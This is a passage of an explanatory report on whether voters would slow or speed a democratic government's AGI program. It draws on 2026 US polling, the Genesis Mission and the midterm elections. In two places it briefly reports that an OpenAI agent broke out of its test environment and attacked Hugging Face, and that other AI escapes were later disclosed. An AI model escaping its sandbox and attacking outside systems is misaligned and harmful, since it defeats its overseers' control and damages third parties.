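# Would Voters Slow or Speed a Government AGI Program?

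## What is a state AGI program, and how could voters affect its pace?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at essentially all of that work. Private companies do most of the development today, but some forecasters expect a democratic government to take it over or direct it because such systems could affect national security. A state AGI program is a government-owned, government-funded or government-directed project to build AGI, including one the government runs through private contractors.

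In a democracy, the people in charge of such a program would answer to voters, who can reward or remove leaders for what they have done. Leaders act with that in mind, which political scientists call electoral accountability. It could change a program's pace, meaning how soon the program reaches and deploys each new level of capability, and how much testing it does first. Whether it would slow the program or speed it up is not obvious. Many people tell pollsters that they want tighter control of AI, which ought to slow it, but politicians also like to have something to show before the next election, which could speed it up.

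In American government documents from late 2026, "Super Intelligence" can mean AI of any kind. President Trump made it the federal government's preferred term for AI on September 29, 2026, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The order gives the term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. That meaning covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people. So the "Super Intelligence for Science" in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) is ordinary AI for research.

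### Forms a program could take

Governments can control AGI development to different degrees. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes the far end of this range as a single project under the direct control of the US government. The most direct way to create one is full nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of the AI companies and runs their laboratories. Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) calls for this. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, argues the opposite and says that every major technological revolution eventually produces such demands. Both are opinion pieces, and nationalization is still only a demand.

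A government could get nearly as much control without owning anything, by contracting with one company to build AGI and keeping scarce computing power from everyone else. The US Defense Production Act lets the president both compel companies to accept contracts that national defense requires and control the distribution of essential materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse pointed out that a president who used both powers might in effect ban the largest AI training runs outside the government's project. A literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but experts dispute whether it would work without the backing of Congress or the courts.

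In a looser arrangement, several companies keep working separately while the government pays them, sets the goal and helps them get supplies ahead of other buyers. Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, suggested something similar when he told Axios (2025) that an AGI project would have to run on contracts with AI companies. He said the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo moon program had relied on contracts with industry.

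The choice between one AGI project and several would affect the pace of development even without pressure from voters. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that pooling the computing power of all the Western companies would speed the work up, while extra bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas would slow it down. It also notes that China might respond by speeding up its own effort or obstructing the American one. The paper does not determine the net effect. This makes the influence of voters harder to measure, because bureaucracy might be the reason a state program moved more slowly than today's companies.

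Programs also differ in how much the public knows about them. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) contrasted the Manhattan Project, which was secret and military, with Apollo, which was public and civilian. They estimated that each cost about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product a year, a share that would be about $100 billion today. They preferred the Apollo model, partly because they expected a secret, militarized program to make the public more suspicious of AI.

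### How near any democracy is

As of December 2026, no democracy has a state AGI program that the public knows of. Two American initiatives resemble one.

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also asked Congress to have the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves a project's orders ahead of other customers'. The report defines AGI as systems that match people across all cognitive domains and also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", a standard closer to superintelligence.

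That plan contains little beyond the goal of a state AGI program. The Commission can only advise, and it left the details to the executive branch. It spelled out two measures, neither of which concerns testing. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks to confront along the way but mainly addressed who should have the technology: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week."

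The Genesis Mission, by contrast, exists and is funded, but AGI is not its aim. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. At the launch, Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared it with the Manhattan Project and Apollo, AIP reported. Its stated purpose is to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The order's six priority fields are advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors, according to Tech Policy Press. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, and the heads of two national laboratories declined to define its success by any single moonshot (MeriTalk, *Energy GENESIS*).

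In its first year, the mission drew more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects. About 15 federal agencies have committed over $5 billion, and industry another $2.5 billion, much of it as computing time and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Even if the agencies spent all $5 billion in a single year, that would be a twentieth of the Apollo-scale figure Chessen and Martell gave. Gil called the mission a "decade-long endeavor" and said money was limiting it.

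The US government has also become a shareholder. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, drawing on an analysis by the Cato Institute, a think tank, lists 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel among the holdings, and Trump has reportedly raised the idea of a stake in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a 5 percent public stake in the leading AI companies. A minority stake gives a government some leverage and a share of the profits, but not a research program. The White House task force of October 2026 is not a research program either, because it is a group of advisers.

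### Four routes from voters to pace

Politicians who expect a government AGI program to lose them votes may make it more cautious long before an election, or they may only publicize it better. Donald Trump's order on AI, which changed only the name of the technology, is a small example of the second response. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the order as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent wanted stricter guardrails and 73 percent would oppose a new data center in their community.

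*Elections replace leaders.* In 2023 President Biden ordered companies that trained the largest AI models to notify the government of their plans and share their safety test results. Hastings-Woodhouse called this the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Trump won the next election, and the rule was gone by the end of January 2025. A House Republican Policy Committee memo described Trump's AI order that month as a way to revoke or revise "burdensome requirements" from the Biden years. An election can change AI policy in this way even if voters weren't thinking about AI.

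But a new government does not always undo what the old one did. The Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* collects remarks by Democrats who would keep the government's shareholdings or make them permanent. One of them, a former Federal Trade Commission official, thought stakes in the AI supply chain would give useful leverage to a president who wanted to regulate the industry. A state AGI program might likewise survive a change of party and pass to people who want it to move at a different pace.

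*Legislators control money and law.* The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) gave the energy secretary 270 days to seek to demonstrate a first working capability, "subject to available appropriations", which Congress decides. For fiscal 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers refused. Senate appropriators then proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices, FedScoop reported. This shows a legislature limiting a program's funding, but it is weaker evidence about voters, since appropriators turn down requests for many reasons. The administration can also bypass Congress in some cases. An analyst at the Cato Institute told CBS News that it had bought its 41 stakes without congressional approval.

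*Press coverage and protest make a choice politically harder.* They can do this between elections, and by making a problem public they can also trigger the other three routes. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and other companies later disclosed more escapes, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. By November, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, the administration was under mounting pressure and its advisers were discussing national standards for reporting such incidents.

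There is less evidence that street protest can change the pace. According to Goble's *Socialism Promises Equality. Fascism Demands Obedience. Both Oppose Liberty*, a personal newsletter hostile to the protesters, police arrested five people who blocked an employee entrance at the AI company Anthropic in November 2026 to try to stop its sale of shares to the public. The sale went ahead nine days later, above the expected price. A single state program might also make malpractice harder to expose, since Forethought's researchers noted that centralizing the work would leave fewer outsiders with both the expertise and the motive to reveal it.

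### Restraint, acceleration, or neither

The restraint hypothesis is that majorities who want slower AI would constrain the government. Voters don't elect the heads of AI companies, but a president who took charge of AGI would be held responsible for the accidents, lost jobs and electricity bills, and opponents could campaign on all of them. Some politicians already favor slower AI, either because they think it will win votes or because they consider it their duty. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, as reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

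The public can restrain a state AGI program only if its wish for restraint affects how people vote and then changes policy. Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. The 71 percent in the Quinnipiac poll measures which side people take, not salience. Someone can want strict rules for AI and still vote based on grocery prices, and a leader who knows this has little reason to fear losing their vote over AI. Responsiveness is how much policy changes when public opinion changes. It can be low even on a salient issue, for instance if leaders believe a foreign rival leaves them no choice.

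The acceleration hypothesis is that elections would speed up the program. Leaders serve short terms and get credit for what voters can see, such as a successful launch. Voters can't easily see the value of six more months of testing that prevent an accident, and a leader's successor may get the credit for it. Competition with China adds to the pressure, because a leader who has promised to win a race will lose support if they seem to be losing. Forethought's researchers raised a similar worry that if the United States centralized AGI development to beat China, slowing down at the crucial time could become politically harder, even with a larger lead.

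The Genesis Mission's calendar is consistent with this hypothesis but is weak evidence for it. The 270-day target fell in the summer of 2026, and in July the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) presented nearly 300 projects, from proposals spanning all 50 states, less than four months before the midterm elections. The timing is convenient for an incumbent party, but a new program has to announce its first grants at some point, and spreading grants around the country does not mean doing the research faster or testing it less.

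A third possibility is that voters would make little difference. The supply of chips, the difficulty of the research and the progress of rival countries might determine the pace instead. The public might care too little to punish anyone, or might not know the program existed.

Past programs can help show whether voters slow a program, speed it up, or have little influence. Evidence that voters slow programs would come from cases in which leaders postponed a milestone or added tests after opinion turned against a program, even though they had the money and engineering to continue. If voters speed programs up, milestones should cluster in the months before elections and testing should shrink at the same time, with less of this pattern under leaders who cannot run again. The case for little influence would be strong if the pace depended only on technical problems and foreign rivals, and was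 about the same in election years as in other years.

Voters could speed up one part of a state AGI program and slow another. For example, a government might rush a demonstration before an election but put off an unpopular data center until after it. The relevant comparison for judging voters' effect on pace is the same program under leaders who faced no election, rather than a private company.

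## Does the public want slower AI, and how firm is that wish?

The restraint hypothesis depends on a majority wanting AI to slow down, and American pollsters have repeatedly found such a majority in 2026. But people can think AI is moving too fast without supporting a pause, and few polls have asked what people would give up for one. The polls also concern AI in general, which today mostly means the products of private companies. People might feel differently about a program run by their own government.

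### How many people think AI is moving too fast

The best recent figure comes from AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. It surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, and 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast" (Associated Press, on Boston 25 News). NORC chooses its panel members at random, whereas many online polls rely on volunteers, so its sample is probably more representative of the whole population. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in 10 also thought the government should prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

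Two polls in the spring worded the question slightly differently. On May 9–11, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" and let people answer too fast, at the right pace or too slowly. Three weeks later, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" and added "don't know" as an answer. The year's lowest figure is from a January Fox News poll, which appears in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

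| Poll (2026) | Who answered | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | voters | 59% | 33% | 6% | RealClearPolling |
| Economist/YouGov, May 9–11 | 1,549 adult citizens | 71% | 27% | 2% | The Economist/YouGov |
| Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 1,604 adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% | The Economist/YouGov |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | Boston 25 News |

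The drop from 71 to 65 percent in three weeks probably came from people choosing "don't know" rather than from anyone changing their mind. In the second poll 12 percent chose that answer, and the shares for "too fast" and "about right" both fell. Among people who gave an opinion, 74 percent said "too quickly", slightly more than before. So a few percentage points of the majority are people who will pick a side if they have to but would rather not.

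Independents may account for much of that soft support. The share of them who said "too fast" fell from 69 percent in the first poll (YouGov, 2026) to 59 percent in the second (YouGov, 2026), while the share of Republicans barely changed, from 68 to 66 percent. Some of the difference could be chance because these groups are small.

None of these questions covered how much slower AI should go or how to slow it down. Some questions about speed don't measure disapproval. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, 51 percent said AI was developing faster than they had expected, but people who welcome that speed could give the same answer. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), however, found that opinions of AI's speed leaned negative, even among younger adults.

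A government could address some of the public's concerns about AI without slowing its research. Fear of extinction is a minority view. In the second Economist/YouGov poll, 22 percent agreed that "if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, then everyone on earth will die", while 50 percent disagreed and the rest weren't sure. Worries about money are more common. In the first poll, 51 percent were very or somewhat worried that AI would replace jobs their family depended on. RealClearPolling also described a poll in which 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21 percent named job losses. A government might satisfy some of these people by paying for its data centers' power and retraining workers.

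### From "too fast" to a pause

Answers vary more when pollsters ask about stopping work. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 48 percent favored pausing the development of more advanced models, 31 percent favored continuing, and about a fifth chose neither.

The same month, Data for Progress, a progressive firm, polled more than 1,300 likely voters on a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The proposal would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68 percent supported both measures and 25 percent opposed them. Support was 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and 63 percent among Republicans.

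Few of those voters could have had a settled opinion of the plan, because Sanders had announced it only the week before. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Voters who first heard of the plan in the survey could only react to the description they were given. The survey also asked about the ban and the pause together, so the 68 percent includes people who wanted only one and accepted the other.

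Advocacy groups paid for several of the polls with high support for a pause. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. It was conducted for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter demanding a six-month pause in AI research. A sponsor can skew the published findings without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions and decides which results to publicize. The "too fast" majority, however, comes from the four polls in the table, which were all produced by news organizations and their polling partners, not by advocates.

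Wording can also raise support unintentionally. People tend to agree with a statement when a survey gives them only that statement to judge, a tendency researchers call acquiescence. Earlier questions can affect answers too. YouGov once reworked a set of questions about AI and human extinction, partly to avoid tilting answers against AI by asking about a pause first, as it had done before.

The AI Policy Institute, which has sponsored much of the polling on AI risk, made it possible to see how large these effects are. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online volunteer panels on June 10–11. Respondents said whether they agreed with a single statement on some questions. For most of the policy questions, they had to choose between two options, each presented with the strongest objection to it.

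The single statements got enormous support. For example, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The results of the paired questions on advanced AI were more varied:

- Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78 to 8 percent.
- Mandatory safety standards beat a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66 to 21 percent.
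- The same ban beat no regulation by 63 to 17 percent.

The ban would last until research proved such systems safe. This is close to the statement that 82 percent had agreed with, except that the ban would start at today's level of capability instead of human level. Yet only 21 percent chose the ban when the alternative was standards, compared with 63 percent when the alternative was no regulation. The institute interpreted this more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a call for prohibition.

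The same thing happened with data centers. People preferred a local ban to data centers with no AI rules, 57 to 21 percent, but when the data centers' AI had to meet safety rules, they preferred the data centers to a ban, 47 to 38 percent.

These results suggest that about a fifth of American voters firmly want AI development to stop for now, and that a much larger group wants rules but will accept a ban if rules aren't offered. The 21 percent figure could be too low, though. The description of the standards included guardrails to prevent AI from making bioweapons or evading human control, and no one knows yet whether standards can do that. If voters doubted that they could, more might favor a ban.

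A state AGI program that continued under strict safety standards could satisfy most voters. How much the standards slowed it would depend on how long the tests took and whether failing one could stop the work. Voters might struggle to tell a demanding test from an easy one, especially if the same government designed both the system and the test.

Few poll questions have mentioned that caution could slow AI. *Instead of Listening to Americans*, by the advocacy group Demand Progress, describes a poll that included one. In that poll, 79 percent of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but 57 percent wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". Demand Progress also cited a Gallup finding that 80 percent wanted the government to prioritize AI safety even if that slowed development. The oversight and Gallup questions both mentioned slower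 progress, so the difference between 57 and 80 percent may come from the word "oversight", which is less attractive than "safety".

### Does the wish survive a mention of China?

A government that built AGI would almost certainly tell voters that China was trying to build it first. Pollsters have tested that argument since 2023, and more respondents have usually sided against it than with it.

In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute and asked five questions that presented the argument for staying ahead of China. Vox reported that a majority rejected the argument each time. In one question, 67 percent said the United States should restrict how powerful AI models can become even at the risk of falling behind China, and 14 percent disagreed. TIME described a similar result from another of the institute's polls in 2024, in which supporters of both parties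 favored some limits.

Polls from other sponsors had similar results. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to AI that managed the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording slightly favored the first option, since few people see themselves as opposed to being careful. America's New Majority Project found that 66 percent preferred policies limiting rapid AI development, with almost no difference between the parties. The group concluded that the prospect of China leading in AI could weaken support for restrictions, though rapid development remained a minority position.

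AP-NORC asked people to rate several goals for government AI policy separately. About 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important. About half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. A person could call all three very important, so the poll doesn't show which goal people would choose if the goals conflicted. A president would try to persuade voters that there was no conflict, and that the way to keep AI under human control was for America to build it first.

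Voters can also try to get both slower AI at home and a lead over China by holding China back. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, about three-quarters of each party supported keeping advanced AI from America's adversaries. To compete with China, a leader could offer voters tighter export controls instead of a fast program at home. Voters are more divided on working with other countries to slow everyone down. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported that in May 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act alone. Six in 10 Democrats favored coordination, and 6 in 10 Republicans opposed it. If many Republicans would not trust an agreement with China, a president from their party might have to choose between racing and slowing down alone.

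A line in a survey question is also a much weaker test than a president making the same case for months. Political scientists use the term "elite cues" for the signals from trusted politicians and experts that citizens use to form their own positions. President Trump has cited China in opposing an AI slowdown, and the gap between the parties may have grown since he took up that argument. In the two spring polls, Democrats were 9 points and then 5 points more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast. In AP-NORC's September poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about half of Republicans.

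The polls used different panels and questions, so the gap may have grown less than it appears. Trump also hasn't fully won over Republicans, since 63 percent of them backed the Sanders and Casar proposal in September. But if his arguments did persuade some of them, a president running a state program could probably weaken opposition within their own party, whose voters a president has most reason to fear losing.

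### Would people trust the government to run it?

Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent thought it was not doing enough. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, put the figure at 65 percent, including 53 percent of Republicans. But these respondents wanted the government to regulate AI, whereas a state AGI program would have it develop AI.

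The polling firm Verasight (2026) asked 1,690 adults in June about powers the government could have over AI. Eighty-nine percent supported making AI companies publish the results of all their internal safety tests, and 81 percent supported letting the federal government block the release of any AI system it considered risky. Fewer, 49 percent, thought the government rather than the companies should have the final say on safety standards. Only 30 percent trusted the government more than prominent AI developers to judge whether a model was safe to release, though some of the other 70 percent may have trusted both equally or neither.

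Public confidence in the government seems to fall as its role grows. People like the idea of officials stopping a dangerous product, but are less sure that officials would know which products are dangerous. In a state AGI program, the government would have to judge its own work instead of restraining a company.

Public ownership is more popular than this might suggest. In the same survey, 69 percent supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund, and 64 percent still did when the question linked the idea to Sanders. Half is ten times the 5 percent stake that OpenAI's chief executive was reportedly floating in July. But such a fund could divide the profits without giving the government any control over research, so a voter could support it and still not want federal officials to run the laboratories.

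Other polls give little sign that Americans would welcome a government-run project. According to RealClearPolling, 39 percent of respondents were confident in 2023 that the federal government could regulate AI properly, and 36 percent were in January 2026, a difference small enough to be chance. In Annenberg's survey, 24 percent expected AI to make government more effective. A program with military uses could meet more resistance. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51 percent opposed letting the military use AI to select targets and 36 percent supported it, though respondents were almost evenly divided on using AI for security surveillance.

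Trust would also depend on who was president. AP-NORC found that 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on it. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. AI regulation divided the parties least, yet 73 percent of Democrats said she would have done better, and only 8 percent of Republicans agreed. Supporters of a state AGI program under one president might well want to slow it under the next, even if their views on AI hadn't changed.

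### Has opinion hardened?

Americans have become more negative about AI since 2025, but they were about as negative in 2023. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. When Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives, the share answering "more harm than good" rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026.

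Opposition to superintelligence was already high in 2023. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reported that 63 percent of American adults supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI that year. In the YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, also from 2023, 63 percent of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. The 68 percent support for the Sanders and Casar proposal is only slightly higher, though the question was different. Opinion moved very little in the three years between these polls, even though AI improved enormously.

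Young adults are an exception. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026. They may also be growing more worried about its speed. In YouGov's poll in early May, 64 percent of adults under 30 said AI was moving too fast, compared with 79 percent of those 65 and older. In the AP-NORC poll in September, people under 30 expressed more concern than people over 60. A reversal within four months is surprising, and the two pollsters' different methods may explain part of it.

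The hacking incidents of summer 2026, including the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, seem a good test of whether events can change people's minds about AI, and opinion did not obviously change after them. About the same share of Americans feared losing control of AI in October 2026 as in August 2025, according to Reuters/Ipsos polls. The share saying the pace of AI was "too fast" was 65 percent just before the summer and 64 percent at the end of September, when even the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

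One likely reason is that most people already held the opinion these incidents would have led them to. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, a month before the attack, 84 percent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should make sure someone addressed it, which left little room for agreement to rise. Many people may also have missed the news or seen it as one more cyberattack. The incidents could still have made AI matter more to people when they vote, but these questions do not measure that.

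If an accident that hurts no one barely changes public opinion, leaders of a state AGI program might expect to get away with one. An accident that killed people or cut off their electricity could have a very different effect, and the 2026 polls don't help predict it.

### What pollsters have not asked

None of these polls asked how fast a government's own AGI program should go. Their questions covered AI in general, rules for companies, or a share of the companies' profits. People who distrust the government might want its program to go slower than a private one. Others might want it to go faster, because they object mainly to companies risking everyone's safety for profit, or because they would see it as a national project like the moon landings. The polls are all American, and voters in a country with less hope of beating China to AGI might think about the race differently.

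To measure how much the wish for slower AI depends on private companies building it, a pollster could split a sample at random. Half would answer questions about AGI built by private companies and half about AGI built by the government, with the same choices of pace and the same warning that delay might help China. Without that comparison, the 64 percent figure for people who say AI is moving too fast could overstate or understate support for slowing a government AGI program.

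## Did concern about AI decide votes in the 2026 US midterm elections?

Concern about AI probably did not decide who controls Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and by most accounts they won because voters were angry about prices, the war with Iran and President Trump. More than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI or data centers had been a major influence on their choice, and nearly every local proposal to restrict data centers passed. But very few voters named AI as the main reason for their vote, and many of the complaints about AI were about electricity and water rather than the speed of AI research.

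### How much AI mattered before the vote

At the start of 2026, AI was a minor but fast-growing issue. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, surveyed 8,559 people online and found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, though no issue had risen more over the previous year. In June, Birnbaum and Allison wrote for Bloomberg that technology regulation still ranked low as an election issue, and that voters were treating AI as part of their wider worries about the economy.

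Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asks registered voters which issues are most important for the president and Congress to focus on, and counts their top five choices. In December 2025 only 7 percent chose AI, near the bottom of a list of about 20 issues, according to its *Navigator Update 12.18.2025* (2025). Its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the share at 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October. By then AI was level with crime and taxes, but still far behind inflation and the cost of living (61 percent), jobs and the economy (44 percent) and health care (41 percent).

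The summer's hacking incidents and the dispute over data centers may both have contributed to AI's rise as a priority. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported that the share of Americans who opposed a data center in their own community rose from 32 percent in December to 58 percent in September.

People came to view AI more favorably that fall while also giving it more priority. In September, 42 percent viewed it favorably and 51 percent unfavorably. By October, 46 percent viewed it favorably and 45 percent unfavorably, as Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) shows. Someone who wants Congress to focus on AI might want strict rules or help for American companies.

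Voters who did care about AI also had trouble telling which party to choose. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in July whose AI policies people agreed with, 23 percent chose the Republicans, 22 percent chose the Democrats and 51 percent chose neither.

### What the exit polls measured

By November 24, Democrats had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and Republicans at least 173, with three races undecided, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). It was the Democrats' largest House majority since the 1990 election. They also won 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

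In NBC News's exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56 percent (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Accounts of the question differ. Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centers, while the Cato Institute (2026) describes similar state results as covering "AI and data centers". If the question combined the two, a voter annoyed by a noisy data center nearby and a voter afraid of superintelligence could have given the same answer.

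CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also put the share at over half, but both networks may have used the same poll. The firm SSRS conducted one very large voter poll for several news organizations, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026).

Other surveys suggest that AI barely affected votes. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said after the election that AI came last among the factors that drove votes, at 1 percent (Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The Cato Institute cited an October poll by The New York Times and Siena in which less than 1 percent called AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote. It also cited a Gallup poll in which they ranked 10th of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

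In an AP-NORC poll shortly before the election, about 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, according to Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*. About 8 in 10 said the same of lowering the cost of living, and about 7 in 10 of ending the war.

Most of this disagreement comes from the form of the question:

| What voters had to do | Poll | Share choosing AI or data centers | Source |
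|---|---|---|---|
| Name the most important issue in their vote | New York Times/Siena, October | under 1% | Cato Institute |
| Say what drove their vote | Cygnal, after the election | 1% | Mills |
| Choose five priorities for the president and Congress | Navigator, October | 21% | Navigator Research |
| Rate possible priorities for the next Congress | AP-NORC, before the election | about 40% | Boston 25 News |
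| Rate data centers as a factor in their vote | NBC exit poll | 56% | Nazzaro and Frazin |

A voter can call many issues "major" but can name only one as the most important. AI probably changed far fewer than 56 percent of votes, because that figure includes people who would have voted the same way regardless. The 1 percent figure, by contrast, leaves out people who cared more about another issue but for whom AI tipped a close decision.

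Even 1 percent of voters can decide a close race. In North Carolina, the Democrat Chuck Hubbard led Representative Virginia Foxx by 330 votes after a recount, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*. But the Democrats won about 40 more House seats than they needed for a majority, so concern about AI would have had to decide dozens of races to determine control of the House.

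### Why AI's effect is hard to separate

Voters who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor reportedly favored Democrats by 65 to 33 percent, a much bigger lead than the party had overall. KJZZ's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups* (2026) reports that Democrats won women by 19 points and men by 2, which implies a lead of roughly 10 points among all voters.

The gap of about 20 points could exist even if AI changed no votes. Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to oppose data centers, so a group of voters who cared about them would contain more Democrats. People who had decided to vote against the president's party might also have called every complaint they had a major factor. And voters who worried about other things also leaned Democratic. In NBC's exit polls, Democrats had the edge on every issue except immigration (Knox, 2026, *Exit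 polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*).

The bigger difficulty is that the same people were unhappy about several things at once. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump. Most voters in its exit poll said that his tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran was the wrong decision. The war, which began in February, had also driven up gas prices (Cyprus Mail, *North Carolina win gives Democrats biggest US House majority since early 1990s*, 2026). An exit poll records how people voted and the reasons they give, but to isolate the effect of AI, a researcher would need to know how they would have voted if AI had not been an issue and gas had been just as expensive and the president just as unpopular.

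It is hard to tell whether concern about AI moved young voters toward Democrats. Voters under 30 favored Democrats by 48 points, 34 points more than in 2024, and adults of that age had also soured on AI more than the rest of the public. But about 6 in 10 voters under 30 said they voted partly to oppose Trump, according to WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026), and young people were also angrier than older voters about the state of the country.

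Some evidence suggests that opposition to data centers won Democrats votes. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, draws on their August survey of 1,000 adults. Among opponents of data centers, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favor Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics.

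This is better evidence than an exit poll, because it compares people with similar politics. But accounting for those traits would not remove the effect of anger about prices or the war. Cause and effect could also run the other way. Some people may have turned against data centers because they disliked Trump, who promoted them enthusiastically.

Two other findings suggest that the effect was small. Most Republicans in CBS's exit poll opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. In Ohio, data centers were a central issue in the Senate race, which Democrat Sherrod Brown won. The Cato Institute found that 55 percent of voters there called the issue a crucial or major factor, about the same as nationally. That share should have been higher if the campaign had made the issue decisive.

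### What the AI industry's money bought

Two rival networks spent heavily on the elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. One, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation. Its donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stricter rules and has support from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other advocates of AI safety.

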